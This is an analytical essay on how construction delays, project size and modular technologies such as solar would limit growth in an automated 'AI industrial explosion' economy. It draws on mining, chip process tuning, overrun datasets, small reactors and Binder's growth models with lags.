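KoBold broke ground on its Zambian copper mine in April 2026, according to Mining Weekly's *KoBold starts work on Zambian copper mine* (2026). It expects to start sinking a shaft in early 2027 and to produce copper in the early 2030s. Miningmx's *KoBold starts development of Zambia copper project* puts the cost at $2.3 billion to $2.5 billion and the planned output at 300,000 tons a year.

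KoBold broke ground on its Zambian copper mine a little over three years after buying a stake in the project, which is quick for a deep deposit. AI may have helped, but KoBold also had wealthy backers and a government eager for the mine. *KoBold Metals targets early-2030s copper output at Zambia project* reports that Zambia wants to more than triple its copper output by 2031.

Most of the remaining schedule depends on other things. KoBold's Josh Goldman told Mining Indaba that depth, water and infrastructure make the project harder. The company has also never built a mine. If the mine produces its first copper in 2032, that will be almost six years after the groundbreaking, and better predictions about where to drill could have shortened little of that time.

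AI exploration could increase the number of discoveries more than it speeds up the development of each mine. If better predictions cut the prospects that Rio Tinto needs for each mine from 2,000 to 500, the same number of prospects would lead to four times as many mines. Each mine would still need studies, permits and construction, and companies already have many undeveloped deposits. Finding deposits as easy to develop as Cadia Hill would be more useful.

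### Tuning a chip-etching step

In process development, AI could save time mainly in choosing experiments. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023), from the chip-equipment maker Lam Research, reports an early controlled comparison of engineers and algorithms. The study turned the tuning of one manufacturing step into a game. Players had to etch a deep, narrow hole of the right shape by choosing a "recipe" of settings such as pressure, power, gas flow and temperature.

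A simulator returned measurements and a picture of the hole after each attempt. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000, and each batch of one or more recipes cost another $1,000. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target.

Six engineers with doctorates played, and a senior engineer succeeded at the lowest cost, $105,000. Three algorithms then made 100 attempts each using Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model from earlier results to choose the next recipe. The algorithms started with no knowledge of etching, and only 13 of their 300 attempts beat the senior engineer's result.

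It worked better to have the expert make the early choices and narrow the range of settings before an algorithm took over. The algorithm had too little data if the handover came too early, and if it came too late, the expert had already spent money on fine adjustments that the algorithm could have made more cheaply. With the best timing and algorithm, the median cost was $52,000, about half of what the expert had spent alone.

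Having an expert hand over to an algorithm halved the cost, but if every batch took equally long, it would have saved only about a fifth of the time. The engineers tested an average of four recipes per batch, while the algorithms tested one. At four recipes per batch, $105,000 pays for 21 batches. If the expert handed over after spending $30,000, or six batches, the remaining $22,000 would pay for 11 single-recipe batches, making 17 in all.

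### Newer systems and automated laboratories

Language models can supply background knowledge that the algorithms of 2023 lacked. *VPEvolve* (2026) describes an AI agent that develops recipes for correcting the masks used to print chips. The agent can read process manuals, inspect the part of the layout where an error occurred and test changes in commercial software. It can also add new rules, whereas older methods only adjust settings that engineers chose in advance. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (2026) describes models that tune a simulated machine for depositing very thin films. Neither system had to wait for real wafers, so these results don't show how much time AI would save in a working fab.

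One automated laboratory tested 30 catalysts in two hours, according to *The convergent laboratory* (2026). *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) reports that another ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, about 40 times as fast as the estimate for doing them by hand.

Software that chooses the next experiment can also reduce how many are necessary. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, a 2025 review by Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, finds that the software's advantage in the quality of results peaks at 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable setting. For a process with four settings, that means 40 to 80 experiments, which would take less than six hours at the catalyst laboratory's pace. They would take 10 to 20 years if each experiment had to wait for the previous wafer to spend three months in a fab. Fabs avoid such a wait by testing many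 wafers at once.

People can sometimes reuse findings from an automated laboratory. In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, researchers extracted rules from an automated search for the best way to grow a semiconductor film. A person following these rules without optimisation software nearly matched the original result in 58 runs.

AI can shorten a project's experiments much more than it shortens the whole project. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* describes a protein-engineering project that took six months with AI, including shipping delays, compared with the usual 6 to 12 months. The researchers thought that better planning could cut this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. This suggests that logistics, more than the experiments, determined how long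 the project took.

### Construction planning and site robots

Measurements of AI's effect on whole construction schedules are scarce. Sinha Roy and colleagues cite earlier research in which digital twins, computer models that engineers update with data from the project, reduced schedule delays by about 20%. Digital twins don't necessarily use AI, and a 20% cut in delay is much less than a 20% cut in construction time. American nuclear plants have opened 35 months late on average, so cutting that delay by 20% would save seven months, or about 6% of the total construction time for a plant planned to take seven years.

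Idaho National Laboratory and the chipmaker Nvidia have set a much more ambitious target of halving reactor development times by using AI in design, licensing, manufacturing and construction, according to Nuclear News' *INL teams with Nvidia in Prometheus project to accelerate nuclear deployment* (2026). They announced it only in February 2026.

AI's effect on construction time is hard to measure because soil, weather, crews and suppliers differ between sites. A company that builds many similar solar farms could use robots at a randomly chosen half of them and compare the opening dates. Counting the panels a robot installs each day would measure only the speed of installation. If robots installed the panels in four weeks instead of eight, but the grid connection wasn't ready until week 12, the farm would open no sooner.

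### Unfinished projects and old procedures

Most large projects that had capable AI available from the start are unfinished, and the finished ones are a biased sample. A project that started in early 2024 and was complete by the end of 2026 took at most three years, whether or not AI helped. Comparing these projects with older ones of all lengths would make AI look more useful than it is. The same bias makes the S&P averages for 1990s mines too low.

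Current results could also understate what AI can do, because most tools have to fit procedures designed for people. Idaho National Laboratory already keeps reactor design data in a linked digital system and plans to let government reviewers search it directly. But the Department of Energy's rules still require separate safety documents, so the laboratory uses AI to write them from the data. If the rules allowed reviewers to work from the data, developers could skip much of the drafting, and reviewers would spend less time checking whether the documents matched the design.

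## Many small units compared with a few large projects

A country that wants to build quickly could also try to avoid slow projects by relying on mass-produced equipment. Researchers call technologies granular if they come in many small, identical units, such as solar panels and batteries, and lumpy if they come in a few large, site-specific projects, such as dams and reactors.

### Why small units are quick

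Suppose a company wants 1,200 MW of power and can spread the work over six years. It can build one large plant, or 24 blocks of 50 MW, one every three months. The large plant produces nothing until the six years are over. The first block starts after three months, and by the end of the sixth year the blocks have generated as much as the finished plant would in almost three years. If the money runs out halfway, the company has 600 MW of working capacity if it chose blocks, but a half-built large plant generates no power.

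The blocks also give the crew 23 chances to correct its mistakes, and a faulty block disables only about 4% of the capacity. Because the blocks don't depend on one another, a company with enough workers and equipment could build all 24 at once and finish in three months. Building them all at once matters most for an industrial explosion, since robots would supply the labor.

### Unit size and speed of adoption

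*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compares energy technologies ranging from household devices to nuclear plants. It plots each technology's unit size or unit cost against nine measures, including how many years the technology took to go from 1% to 50% of its market.

Technologies with cheaper units spread faster, but unit cost explained only 22% of the variation in speed. Cars, for example, are fairly small but spread slowly because they needed roads and changed how people lived. Smaller units also had higher learning rates, meaning costs fell more with each doubling of experience. Unit size explained 33% of the variation in learning rates, and this result held when the researchers removed the savings that come from making each unit bigger.

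The link with lifetime was much stronger, at 80%. Small units wear out sooner, so owners replace them sooner. This makes it easier to escape "lock-in", in which long-lived equipment and the systems around it keep an old technology in use.

These comparisons cover one factor at a time, and Wilson and colleagues acknowledge leaving out others, such as profitability. Market share also doesn't measure construction time. A technology can spread slowly because few people want it, even if a factory makes each unit in an hour.

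### Overruns by type of project

Two large sets of project records give more direct evidence on construction, though mostly on cost. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares final costs with budgets for 11,011 projects of 23 types. Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu of Boston University made the same comparison in 2025 for 662 energy projects in 83 countries. Power Magazine's *Beyond Traditional Controls* and pv magazine report their results.

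| Project type | Average overrun (Flyvbjerg) | Share more than 50% over budget (Flyvbjerg) | Average overrun (Sovacool and Ryu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 1% | 2% | −2% |
| Transmission lines | 8% | 4% | −4% |
| Wind | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Pipelines | 14% | 10% | – |
| Roads | 15% | 10% | – |
| Fossil-fuel plants | 18% | 15% | 10% |
| Mines | 27% | 17% | – |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | 37% | 37% |
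| Nuclear plants | 120% | 55% | 103% |

Delays follow a similar pattern. The average project in the Boston study took almost two years longer than planned, according to Hurley, writing for the university. Nuclear plants took 64% longer than planned and geothermal plants 59%, while solar farms kept close to schedule.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues classify the first four types in the table as "modular natives", meaning they were made of repeated standard parts from the start. These overran by 12% on average, against 54% for everything else. Extreme overruns were also rarer. In the curves they fitted, modular projects that cost four times their budget are about a sixth as common as those that cost twice their budget, while for other projects they are half as common.

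The comparison overstates the difference between modular projects and the rest. Nobody has a good measure of modularity, so the researchers took the four project types with the smallest overruns and argued that these were the modular ones. Any four types chosen this way would have smaller overruns than the rest. Pipelines make up 71% of the modular group, and roads, which are in the other group, did almost exactly as well. More than half of the other group consists of IT projects, which are poor evidence about construction. Without them, the group's average overrun falls from 54% to 33%. A real difference probably remains, because solar farms and reactors are so far apart in both datasets.

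### Separating size from technology

Sovacool and Ryu found that the risk of cost escalation rose sharply for projects above 1,561 MW. Most power plants that large are dams, reactors or coal plants, so the threshold may partly reflect the type of plant rather than its size.

Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent (2014), in *Risk, innovation, electricity infrastructure and construction cost overruns*, compared projects of different sizes within each technology, using 401 projects built between 1936 and 2014. Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* summarises the results: larger dams overran more than smaller ones, nuclear plants overran whatever their size, and larger solar farms, wind farms and fossil-fuel plants overran less than smaller ones. Wilson and colleagues, who studied 350 projects, agree with these results for solar and wind but not for reactors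 and fossil-fuel plants.

A big project is therefore not a problem in itself if it consists of small units. But besides being smaller than reactors, solar panels have no moving parts, hold no radioactive material and don't need thick concrete around them. A better test of the effect of unit size would keep the technology the same and shrink the unit, as developers of small modular reactors are trying to do.

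### Small modular reactors

So far, smaller reactors have not been quicker to build. Russia's floating plant, *Akademik Lomonosov*, has two reactors of 35 MW each and took more than twelve years from the start of construction in 2007 to its first power. China's HTR-PM, about 200 MW, took nine years, from 2012 to 2021. China started building the 125 MW Linglong One in July 2021 and planned to have it operating in 2026. Even on that schedule, it would take about five years to build, as long as Zhangzhou 1 took, which is around nine times as powerful. The American test reactors of 2026 were built much faster, but none of them was a power plant.

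All of these were the first of their kind, and the case for small reactors depends on the later ones. According to Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles*, Flyvbjerg expected the first small reactors to have the same troubles as large ones and was unsure whether small reactors would ever work well. In 2025, the Canadian province of Ontario approved four identical 300 MW reactors at one site, and it aims to finish the first by the end of 2030. This project should provide better evidence by showing whether the fourth reactor takes much less time to build than the first.

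Building reactors also gives far fewer chances to learn than making solar panels does. A hundred gigawatts would take about 330 reactors of 300 MW, or roughly 170 million panels. If construction time fell by 10% with each doubling of the number built, the hundredth reactor would take half as long as the first. But dozens of companies are developing different designs. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), which studies equipment for making hydrogen, notes that when competing variants differ substantially, experience with one is of limited help in building another. If ten reactor designs split the hundred orders equally, each would reach only its tenth unit, and construction time would fall by 30% instead of 50%.

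### How fast solar and batteries have grown

China's solar capacity grew 40,000-fold between 2009 and 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Solar Power Capacity Soars 40,000-Fold in 16 Years*. That is about fifteen doublings in sixteen years, close to the pace that Binder predicts for the whole economy. But the growth started from almost nothing, and the world's largest manufacturing sector could supply everything it needed. Repetition also made solar much cheaper. Installation costs have fallen 88% since 2010, according to figures from IRENA, the International Renewable Energy Agency, reported in *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (Kizhakedath, 2026).

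The world added 664 GW of solar in 2025 (Casey, 2026), or 634 GW by the IEA's count. China accounted for more than half. In May, its best month, developers connected about 93 GW before less generous pricing rules took effect. At an average output of 13% of capacity, the panels connected that month generate as much electricity as about thirteen large reactors. Batteries have grown quickly too. China added about 60 GW of grid storage in 2025, mostly lithium batteries, out of roughly 100 GW added worldwide.

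The IEA then expected solar installations to fall to 547 GW in 2026, the first decline in more than a decade (Øvrebø 2026, *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*). The same article reports a forecast of 556 GW from the research firm BloombergNEF, which expects China's installations to drop from 383 GW to 243 GW (Joule Post 2026, *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters*). China added only 14 GW in July (Touriño Jacobo 2026, *China adds 14.1GW solar PV in July as renewables installations rebound*). By October its total capacity was growing at 16% a year, a rate that would double it in about four and a half years (Xinhua 2026, *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦*).

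Lower power prices and overloaded grids caused this slump, rather than any problem with the panels. Chinese producers now have to sell their power at market prices, which are much lower than the old fixed ones. Several large markets also have so much midday solar that operators must switch some of it off to avoid overloading the grid. An automated economy that needed enormous amounts of electricity would have plenty of buyers, so the slump is weak evidence about how fast it could install panels. The grid limits are more relevant, because more demand doesn't help a solar farm that can't deliver power to its customers.

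### The minimal solar system

Binder's minimal solar design takes the granular approach about as far as it can go. If a power system puts all its output into building more of itself, its growth rate can't exceed one divided by its energy payback time, the time it takes to produce the energy used to build it.

In Binder's model of an all-electric economy that runs on solar farms like today's, the power sector has a payback time of about 1.6 years. This limits growth to 0.64 a year, a doubling time of 13 months. Other needs lower the limit for the whole economy to 0.48 a year, a doubling time of about 17 months.

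Most of the material in a modern panel is there to help it survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder's one-year plastic film weighs about 100 grams per square metre, against roughly 10 kilograms for a glass panel. With battery storage and a 1,000 km power line, the construction energy for each watt of average output is:

| Part | Megajoules per watt |
|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 |
| Cables, converters and power line | 0.57 |
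| Batteries | 0.17 |
| Total | 0.90 |

One watt is one joule per second, so the system recovers 0.90 megajoules in 900,000 seconds, or about ten days. Nearly two-thirds of the energy goes into moving the electricity. Without storage or a long power line, recovery would take under two days.

The factories that make the parts need energy too. An aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules to build and makes metal that embodies 62 terajoules a year, so it takes about 16 days of operation before the energy in its output matches the energy used to build it. In a slow economy that hardly matters, because the cell runs for years. In an economy growing at rate *g*, the average machine is only 1/*g* old, so the energy cost of factories rises with the growth rate. The maximum rate then satisfies

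*g*(*T* + *gK*) = 1

where *T* is the ten-day payback without factories and *K*, about 154 days squared, adds up the contributions of 36 kinds of plant. The solution is 0.054 a day, a doubling time of 13 days. Allowing for processing time and for the time to build the factories lengthens it to 16. If the factories needed as much capital as today's, the system would take about a month to double.

Several parts of this design are unproven. The panels use perovskite tandem cells, in which two thin layers of crystal absorb different colours of light. The best laboratory cells of this type convert 28% of sunlight into electricity, and Binder assumes 25% for complete panels. The batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into iron, need a catalyst that lasts a year, but laboratories have run it for only hundreds of hours. The calculation also assumes abundant robot labour and factories that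 take two to five weeks to build, whereas Tesla's battery factory in Shanghai took nine months.

Film panels that deliver 40 watts per square metre would have to cover 450,000 square kilometres, about the area of Sweden, to supply the 18 TW that the world uses now. Robots would replace all the film every year and dispose of some 45 million tonnes of old film.

Even if everything worked, the two-week limit would apply only to energy. Binder finds that, with present production methods and today's mix of energy sources, making energy free would raise the whole economy's maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year. Output would still take five and a half months to double, because machine tools, steel and other capital goods would then limit growth. Binder also thinks robot and chip production could be harder to speed up than energy production because the supply chains are longer.

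### Large projects behind small units

Small units are often cheap because large factories make them. Wilson and colleagues cite research that attributes more than a third of the fall in solar panel costs between 2001 and 2012 to much larger factories. Those factories need glass, metal and chemicals from even larger plants. Wilson and colleagues also note that there is no small-scale substitute for steel and cement plants. A fast build-out would also need ports to move the materials.

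Power lines have some of the smallest overruns in both datasets, but American companies completed only 322 miles of the highest-voltage lines in 2024, against a government target of 5,000 miles a year, according to Power Magazine. Flyvbjerg's records start at the final decision to invest, so they leave out the years that developers spend getting permission to cross other people's land. Even projects made of many small units tend to need permission as a whole. A solar farm with a million panels may need only one permit, but its developer can't install any panels before getting it.

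Some plants now built as single large projects could be divided into smaller units. An aluminium smelter is already a long row of identical cells, and Binder's version of one cell makes about 800 tonnes a year. Furnaces are harder to divide because a small one has more wall for each tonne it holds, so it loses more heat and burns more fuel per tonne. An owner who badly wanted to open sooner might accept the extra fuel use. Makers of the most advanced chips don't have this option because nobody sells a small EUV machine.

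## How construction delays change the doubling time

Splitting a project into small units lets some of its capital start work sooner. The benefit depends on how much delays slow a self-expanding economy's growth. Binder's growth rate of 0.79 a year, with plants running round the clock, assumes no delay. Growth models represent delay as a lag between committing resources to new capital and that capital starting to produce.

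### One kind of capital and one lag

Imagine an economy with a single kind of capital that reinvests all its output. Each working unit produces *a* units of new capital a year, but a new unit takes *L* years to start work. The capital that starts work today is what the economy began building *L* years ago, when it was smaller. If *K*(*t*) is the working stock at time *t*, then

d*K*/d*t* = *aK*(*t* − *L*).

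If the stock grows steadily at rate *g*, it was e^(−*gL*) times its present size *L* years ago. The equation becomes

*g* = *a*e^(−*gL*).

Because *g* is on both sides, this is easiest to solve by trial. With *a* = 0.79 and a one-year lag, a guess of 0.79 makes the right side 0.36, which is too low. A guess of 0.36 makes it 0.55, which is too high. The two sides match at 0.49.

The last column of the table applies to an economy that has no projects under way when the expansion begins.

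| Lag (years) | Steady growth rate | Steady doubling time (years) | First doubling from a standing start (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 4.3 | 11.3 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 5.8 | 17.3 |

An economy can double in under six years even when everything in it takes sixteen years to build, because a working plant starts more copies of itself before the first one opens. In sixteen years it starts 12.6 copies, which then open one after another.

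A growth rate of 0.12 a year compounds to about 13% annually. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts China's sustained growth during its boom at around 10% a year, with a peak of about 15%. The paper calls growth explosive above 30% a year, and in this simple model growth would stay above that threshold with any lag shorter than 4.2 years.

The first doubling takes much longer. With a sixteen-year lag, nothing new opens for sixteen years, and the stock then takes another 15 months to double. A real economy would already have some projects under way, but only enough for ordinary growth. Long lead times could therefore rule out an explosion within a decade without ruling out fast growth later.

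The formula also ignores wear. Suppose a tenth of the capital wore out each year, and *a* were 0.89 to keep growth without a lag at 0.79. A one-year lag would then give a doubling time of 1.5 years instead of 1.4, and a sixteen-year lag would give 7.3 years instead of 5.8. Capital would keep growing, because each unit would be used to start building about nine others over an average life of ten years.

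### A few slow items among many fast ones

In a real economy, a lathe might arrive in weeks and a smelter in years. If production needs several kinds of capital in fixed proportions, and kind *i* makes up a share *wᵢ* of the total and has lag *Lᵢ*, the equation becomes

*g*(*w*₁e^(*gL*₁) + *w*₂e^(*gL*₂) + …) = *a*.

The economy grows by a factor of e^(*gL*) during the lag. Slow capital will serve that larger economy when it opens, so builders have to start e^(*gL*) times as much of it as they would if it opened immediately.

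Suppose 99% of capital starts work immediately and the other 1% starts after a delay. A two-year delay raises the doubling time only slightly, from 0.88 years to 0.91. The doubling time is 1.1 years with a five-year delay, 1.6 with ten and 2.2 with sixteen. With a sixteen-year delay, about 60% of all investment goes to the slow 1% of working capital.

These figures help settle the exchange about chips in the comments under *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Binder's answer was to expand chip production ahead of everything else. That seems right for a small sector with a two-year lag, but it would be extremely expensive if the lag were sixteen years.

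But a mine with a sixteen-year lead time has a shorter lag in this sense, because most of the money goes into construction near the end. Suppose a mining company spends 5% of a mine's cost ten years before opening and the rest an average of one year before. If mines are 1% of all capital and everything else has no lag, the economy doubles in 1.1 years. Early work costs little, so when growth is steady, companies could afford to do it well ahead of demand.

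If the economy grew about 500-fold in the ten years it takes to open a mine, mining companies would need to start work each year on about 500 times as many deposits as the number of mines they opened that year. A shortage of deposits would probably limit them before a shortage of money did.

### Binder's results with delays

*The AI Industrial Explosion* adds separate lags for structures and equipment to the full input-output calculation. Structures, which include factories and power plants, make up about half of all capital by value. At an interest rate of 5%, a two-year wait adds about 10% to the cost of capital. The wait adds far more in an economy growing at 0.48 a year, because the same resources could have multiplied 2.6 times elsewhere in those two years.

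The table gives annual growth rates, with doubling times in years in brackets.

| Equipment lag | No structure lag | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 (0.9) | 0.68 (1.0) | 0.60 (1.2) | 0.49 (1.4) |
| 0.1 year | 0.75 (0.9) | 0.66 (1.1) | 0.59 (1.2) | 0.48 (1.4) |
| 6 months | 0.64 (1.1) | 0.58 (1.2) | 0.54 (1.3) | 0.46 (1.5) |

These lags are shorter than construction times because builders buy materials throughout a project, such as steel at the start and wiring at the end. If spending on a factory that takes a year to build is even, the average purchase is made six months before completion, so Binder takes the lag as half the construction time. A two-year lag for structures therefore corresponds to about four years of construction.

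The misleading 168-day figure for Tesla's Shanghai factory has little effect on Binder's main result, which assumes a six-month structure lag and so allows for a year of construction. With a one-month equipment lag and extraction that needs twice as much capital as now, growth with maintenance stops is 0.59 a year, down from 0.70 before adding the lags. With no stops, it is 0.95.

Consumption slows growth more than these lags do. When *The AI Industrial Explosion* also assumes that people consume the share of output suggested by economists' standard saving models, the growth rate falls from 0.59 to 0.32 a year, a doubling time of 2.2 years. Binder wrote in August 2026 that the economy would still double in "well under two years" with construction delays included, but this is true only if owners reinvest most of its output.

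Using half the construction time as the average delay leaves out ramp-up. If a factory's output rises evenly from zero to full capacity over its first year, all its capital is in effect idle for another six months. Adding those six months to the usual lags for both structures and equipment would cut growth from 0.66 to about 0.53. Ramp-up takes longer than a year at many fabs and smelters. But a fab's owner buys most of the tools late in construction, so the average dollar is idle for less than half the construction time if the tools then work as planned.

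Binder later gave each industry its own lag and added commissioning time for 19 industries, including metals, cement, chemicals and chips. That calculation also includes the time materials spend in transport and processing. The resulting growth rate is 0.68 a year, so the cruder method with two lags did not greatly understate the effect of delays.

### The first doubling of energy output

Delays matter much more while the economy is still changing its mix of industries. Without delays, Binder's planner doubles American energy output in 2.4 years. The doubling takes about four years with an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years, and 5.6 years with a one-year lag.

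A one-year lag therefore adds more than three years to the doubling time, probably because the expansion needs several rounds of building, each with its own wait. The economy is short of machine tools, so it must first make more of them, then use them to make the equipment for metalworks and turbine factories, and only then build most of the new power plants. Binder finds that the doubling time rises roughly linearly with the lag. If that continued beyond the range in the model, a two-year lag would put the first doubling almost nine years away.

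Later doublings are faster. If the economy reinvests up to half its output and construction delays last half a year, energy output takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 to double again. With a one-year delay and 30% reinvested, the first doubling takes 6.7 years, and the second is still incomplete after ten years in total.

All of these figures start from full automation and assume that builders are already experienced. Binder acknowledges that early construction could be slower while robots are still learning, and that investors might take time to react. The economy might also have begun to shift towards machinery before full automation, which would save time.

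### The assumptions behind short lags

For the industry-specific lags, Binder assumes that regulation takes no time and that building and commissioning happen at the fastest speed anyone has demonstrated, with robots working day and night and more parts arriving prefabricated. The lags include the time suppliers need to make each item, but not their waiting lists.

The last choice makes a large difference for some goods. A large transformer takes about three months to make, but American buyers have recently waited around two and a half years. Binder uses nine to twelve months for an aircraft and a year for a ship's hull, although buyers of either may wait several years. Some physical processes stay at their present length, such as the curing of precast concrete, which takes two weeks.

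**Regulation.** When a finished solar farm waits two years for a grid connection, all of its capital sits idle. At a growth rate of 0.6 per year, the economy could have multiplied that capital 3.3 times in the meantime. A two-year wait for a permit before construction ties up very little capital. Setting regulatory time to zero is therefore less unrealistic for steady growth than it sounds, provided that developers can apply early and officials can handle the applications. If output doubled every year and reviews took 4.5 years, developers would have to apply for about 23 times as many projects as they were opening. In the first years, when nobody has applied ahead, the full review time delays the expansion.

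The assumption that every site could be built at record speed largely depends on the assumption about backlogs. The record builds had experienced crews and priority from suppliers. Robots could give every site crews like these, but suppliers can't give every site priority. If suppliers' capacity grew in step with demand, no site would need it.

Leaving backlogs out of the construction delay is right for steady growth, because including them would count the same shortage twice. A backlog forms when a supplier has too few factories for its orders, and the input-output calculation already includes the capital for those factories.

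Steady growth rates can hide a shortage in the first years. If a company makes 20 turbines a year and has orders for 100, a new buyer waits five years. If the company doubled its output every year, making 20, then 40, then 80, the buyer would still wait two and a half years.

Binder's model of the transition covers part of this problem, because it limits each industry's output to its capacity. But it has only 71 industries, so it treats simple metalworks as if they could cast turbine blades.

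### What ordinary lead times would give

The one-sector formula shows how much the doubling time depends on these choices. Suppose every kind of capital had a lag of 55 months, the recent median wait from grid request to operation for an American power plant. The economy would then double every 2.8 years in steady growth, but the first doubling would take almost six years. With a lag of ten years, close to the time needed to build a reactor in a country out of practice, the steady doubling time would be 4.3 years and the first doubling would take 11.3.

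The steady figures are pessimistic because they are calculated as if owners spent all the money on the first day. This affects the figures for the first doubling less, since a plant that opens in 55 months adds nothing to output before then, however late its owner paid for it. These figures are still too pessimistic for the whole economy, where many machines arrive within months and existing plants can run longer hours.

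Assuming a fixed lag may also be too optimistic. Epoch AI argues that lead times grow as projects get larger, and that investors in AI computing would rather expand in steps, checking the returns after each, than commit to a thousandfold increase at once. If investors watched each new group of factories run for a year before reinvesting its output, a one-year lag would become two years, and the doubling time would rise from 1.4 years to 1.9.

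### When some projects finish early

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model of delays, actual investment catches up gradually with what savers put in. This is equivalent to letting some projects finish almost immediately and others take much longer, with an average delay of *τ* years. If *a* is the growth rate without delay, after allowing for consumption, steady growth satisfies

*g* = *a*/(1 + *gτ*).

If the average delay equals 1/*a*, growth falls to about 62% of its original rate. For *a* = 0.79, the delay is 15 months and the doubling time is 1.4 years. With an average delay of 16 years, the economy would double in 3.6 years if project times vary, compared with 5.8 years if every project took exactly 16. The difference arises because quick projects start producing new capital while slow ones are still unfinished.

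Variation in construction times helps only when the projects are interchangeable. If one solar farm opens in six months and another in four years, the first can already power new factories. But if a factory needs both a building that takes six months and a transformer that takes four years, the building sits idle until the transformer arrives. In the second case, slow-to-build capital worth 1% of the total can more than double the doubling time.

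Erdil and Besiroglu think delays of a few years are likely, but conclude that their effect "can be safely ignored" compared with the uncertainty about how productive automated capital would be and how much people would save. That is fair if the question is whether growth could become many times faster than today's, but delays matter more near their own threshold of 0.3 a year. An economy that would just reach 0.3 without delays would grow at only 0.185 with an average delay of 3.3 years. To reach 0.3 despite that delay, it would have to grow at 0.6 without it. Binder's figure of 0.79 is above 0.6, but would fall below it if people consumed half of the output.

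"Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments" rates it unlikely (a probability of 10% to 33%) that scarce inputs such as land, energy or slowly built capital would prevent explosive growth. Part of the reasoning is that growth of 30% a year is only twice China's peak rate. China's example shows that a large economy can build much faster than rich countries do now, but China could import machines and copy methods that others had already developed, while the world as a whole has no one to import from.

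### Faster production methods

Better methods of production raise *a*, but a long lag reduces the benefit. The table shows what happens in the one-sector formula if every machine produces new capital twice as fast.

| Lag (years) | Doubling time at *a* = 0.79 (years) | Doubling time at *a* = 1.58 (years) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.93 | 35% |
| 5 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 25% |
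| 16 | 5.8 | 4.7 | 20% |

When the construction lag is long, growth rises only with the logarithm of *a*, because new capital takes as long to build as before, however many units the economy starts at once.

Binder's estimates for better methods already include the short, industry-specific lags. The changes described earlier, such as removing offices and building cheaper equipment, would together raise growth to between 1.28 and 1.41 a year without reviving any old methods. The higher figure relies on guesses by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, about how much cheaper engineers could make each kind of equipment.

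Another version lets the economy choose among the methods American industry used in 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. This choice replaces the separate estimate for using more labour and less machinery. Binder found 97 industries whose products are similar enough across the years to compare. Growth then reaches 1.69 to 1.84 a year, a doubling time of about five months. Growth is 1.12 a year if the comparison covers only goods that Binder can measure in physical units such as tonnes, and the only other change is to remove facilities for people.

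If new methods could give a growth rate of 2 a year without any lag, the economy could double every six months only if the average lag were about three months or less. A one-year lag would lengthen the doubling time to almost ten months. Halving that lag would cut the doubling time to 7.3 months, nearly as much as doubling every machine's productivity, which would cut it to 6.9.
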